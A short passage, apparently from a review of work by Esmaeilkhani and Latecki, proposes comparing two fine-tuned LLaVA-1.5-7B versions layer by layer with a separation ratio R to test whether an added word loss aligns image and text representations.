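Anyone who has the models could do part of this without new training. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki already have two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one fine-tuned with the text loss alone and one with the word loss added. They could run both on a few hundred pictures and compute $R$, the distance between the group averages relative to the spread within the groups, at each layer. This would show at which layers, if any, the added loss brings image and text closer together.
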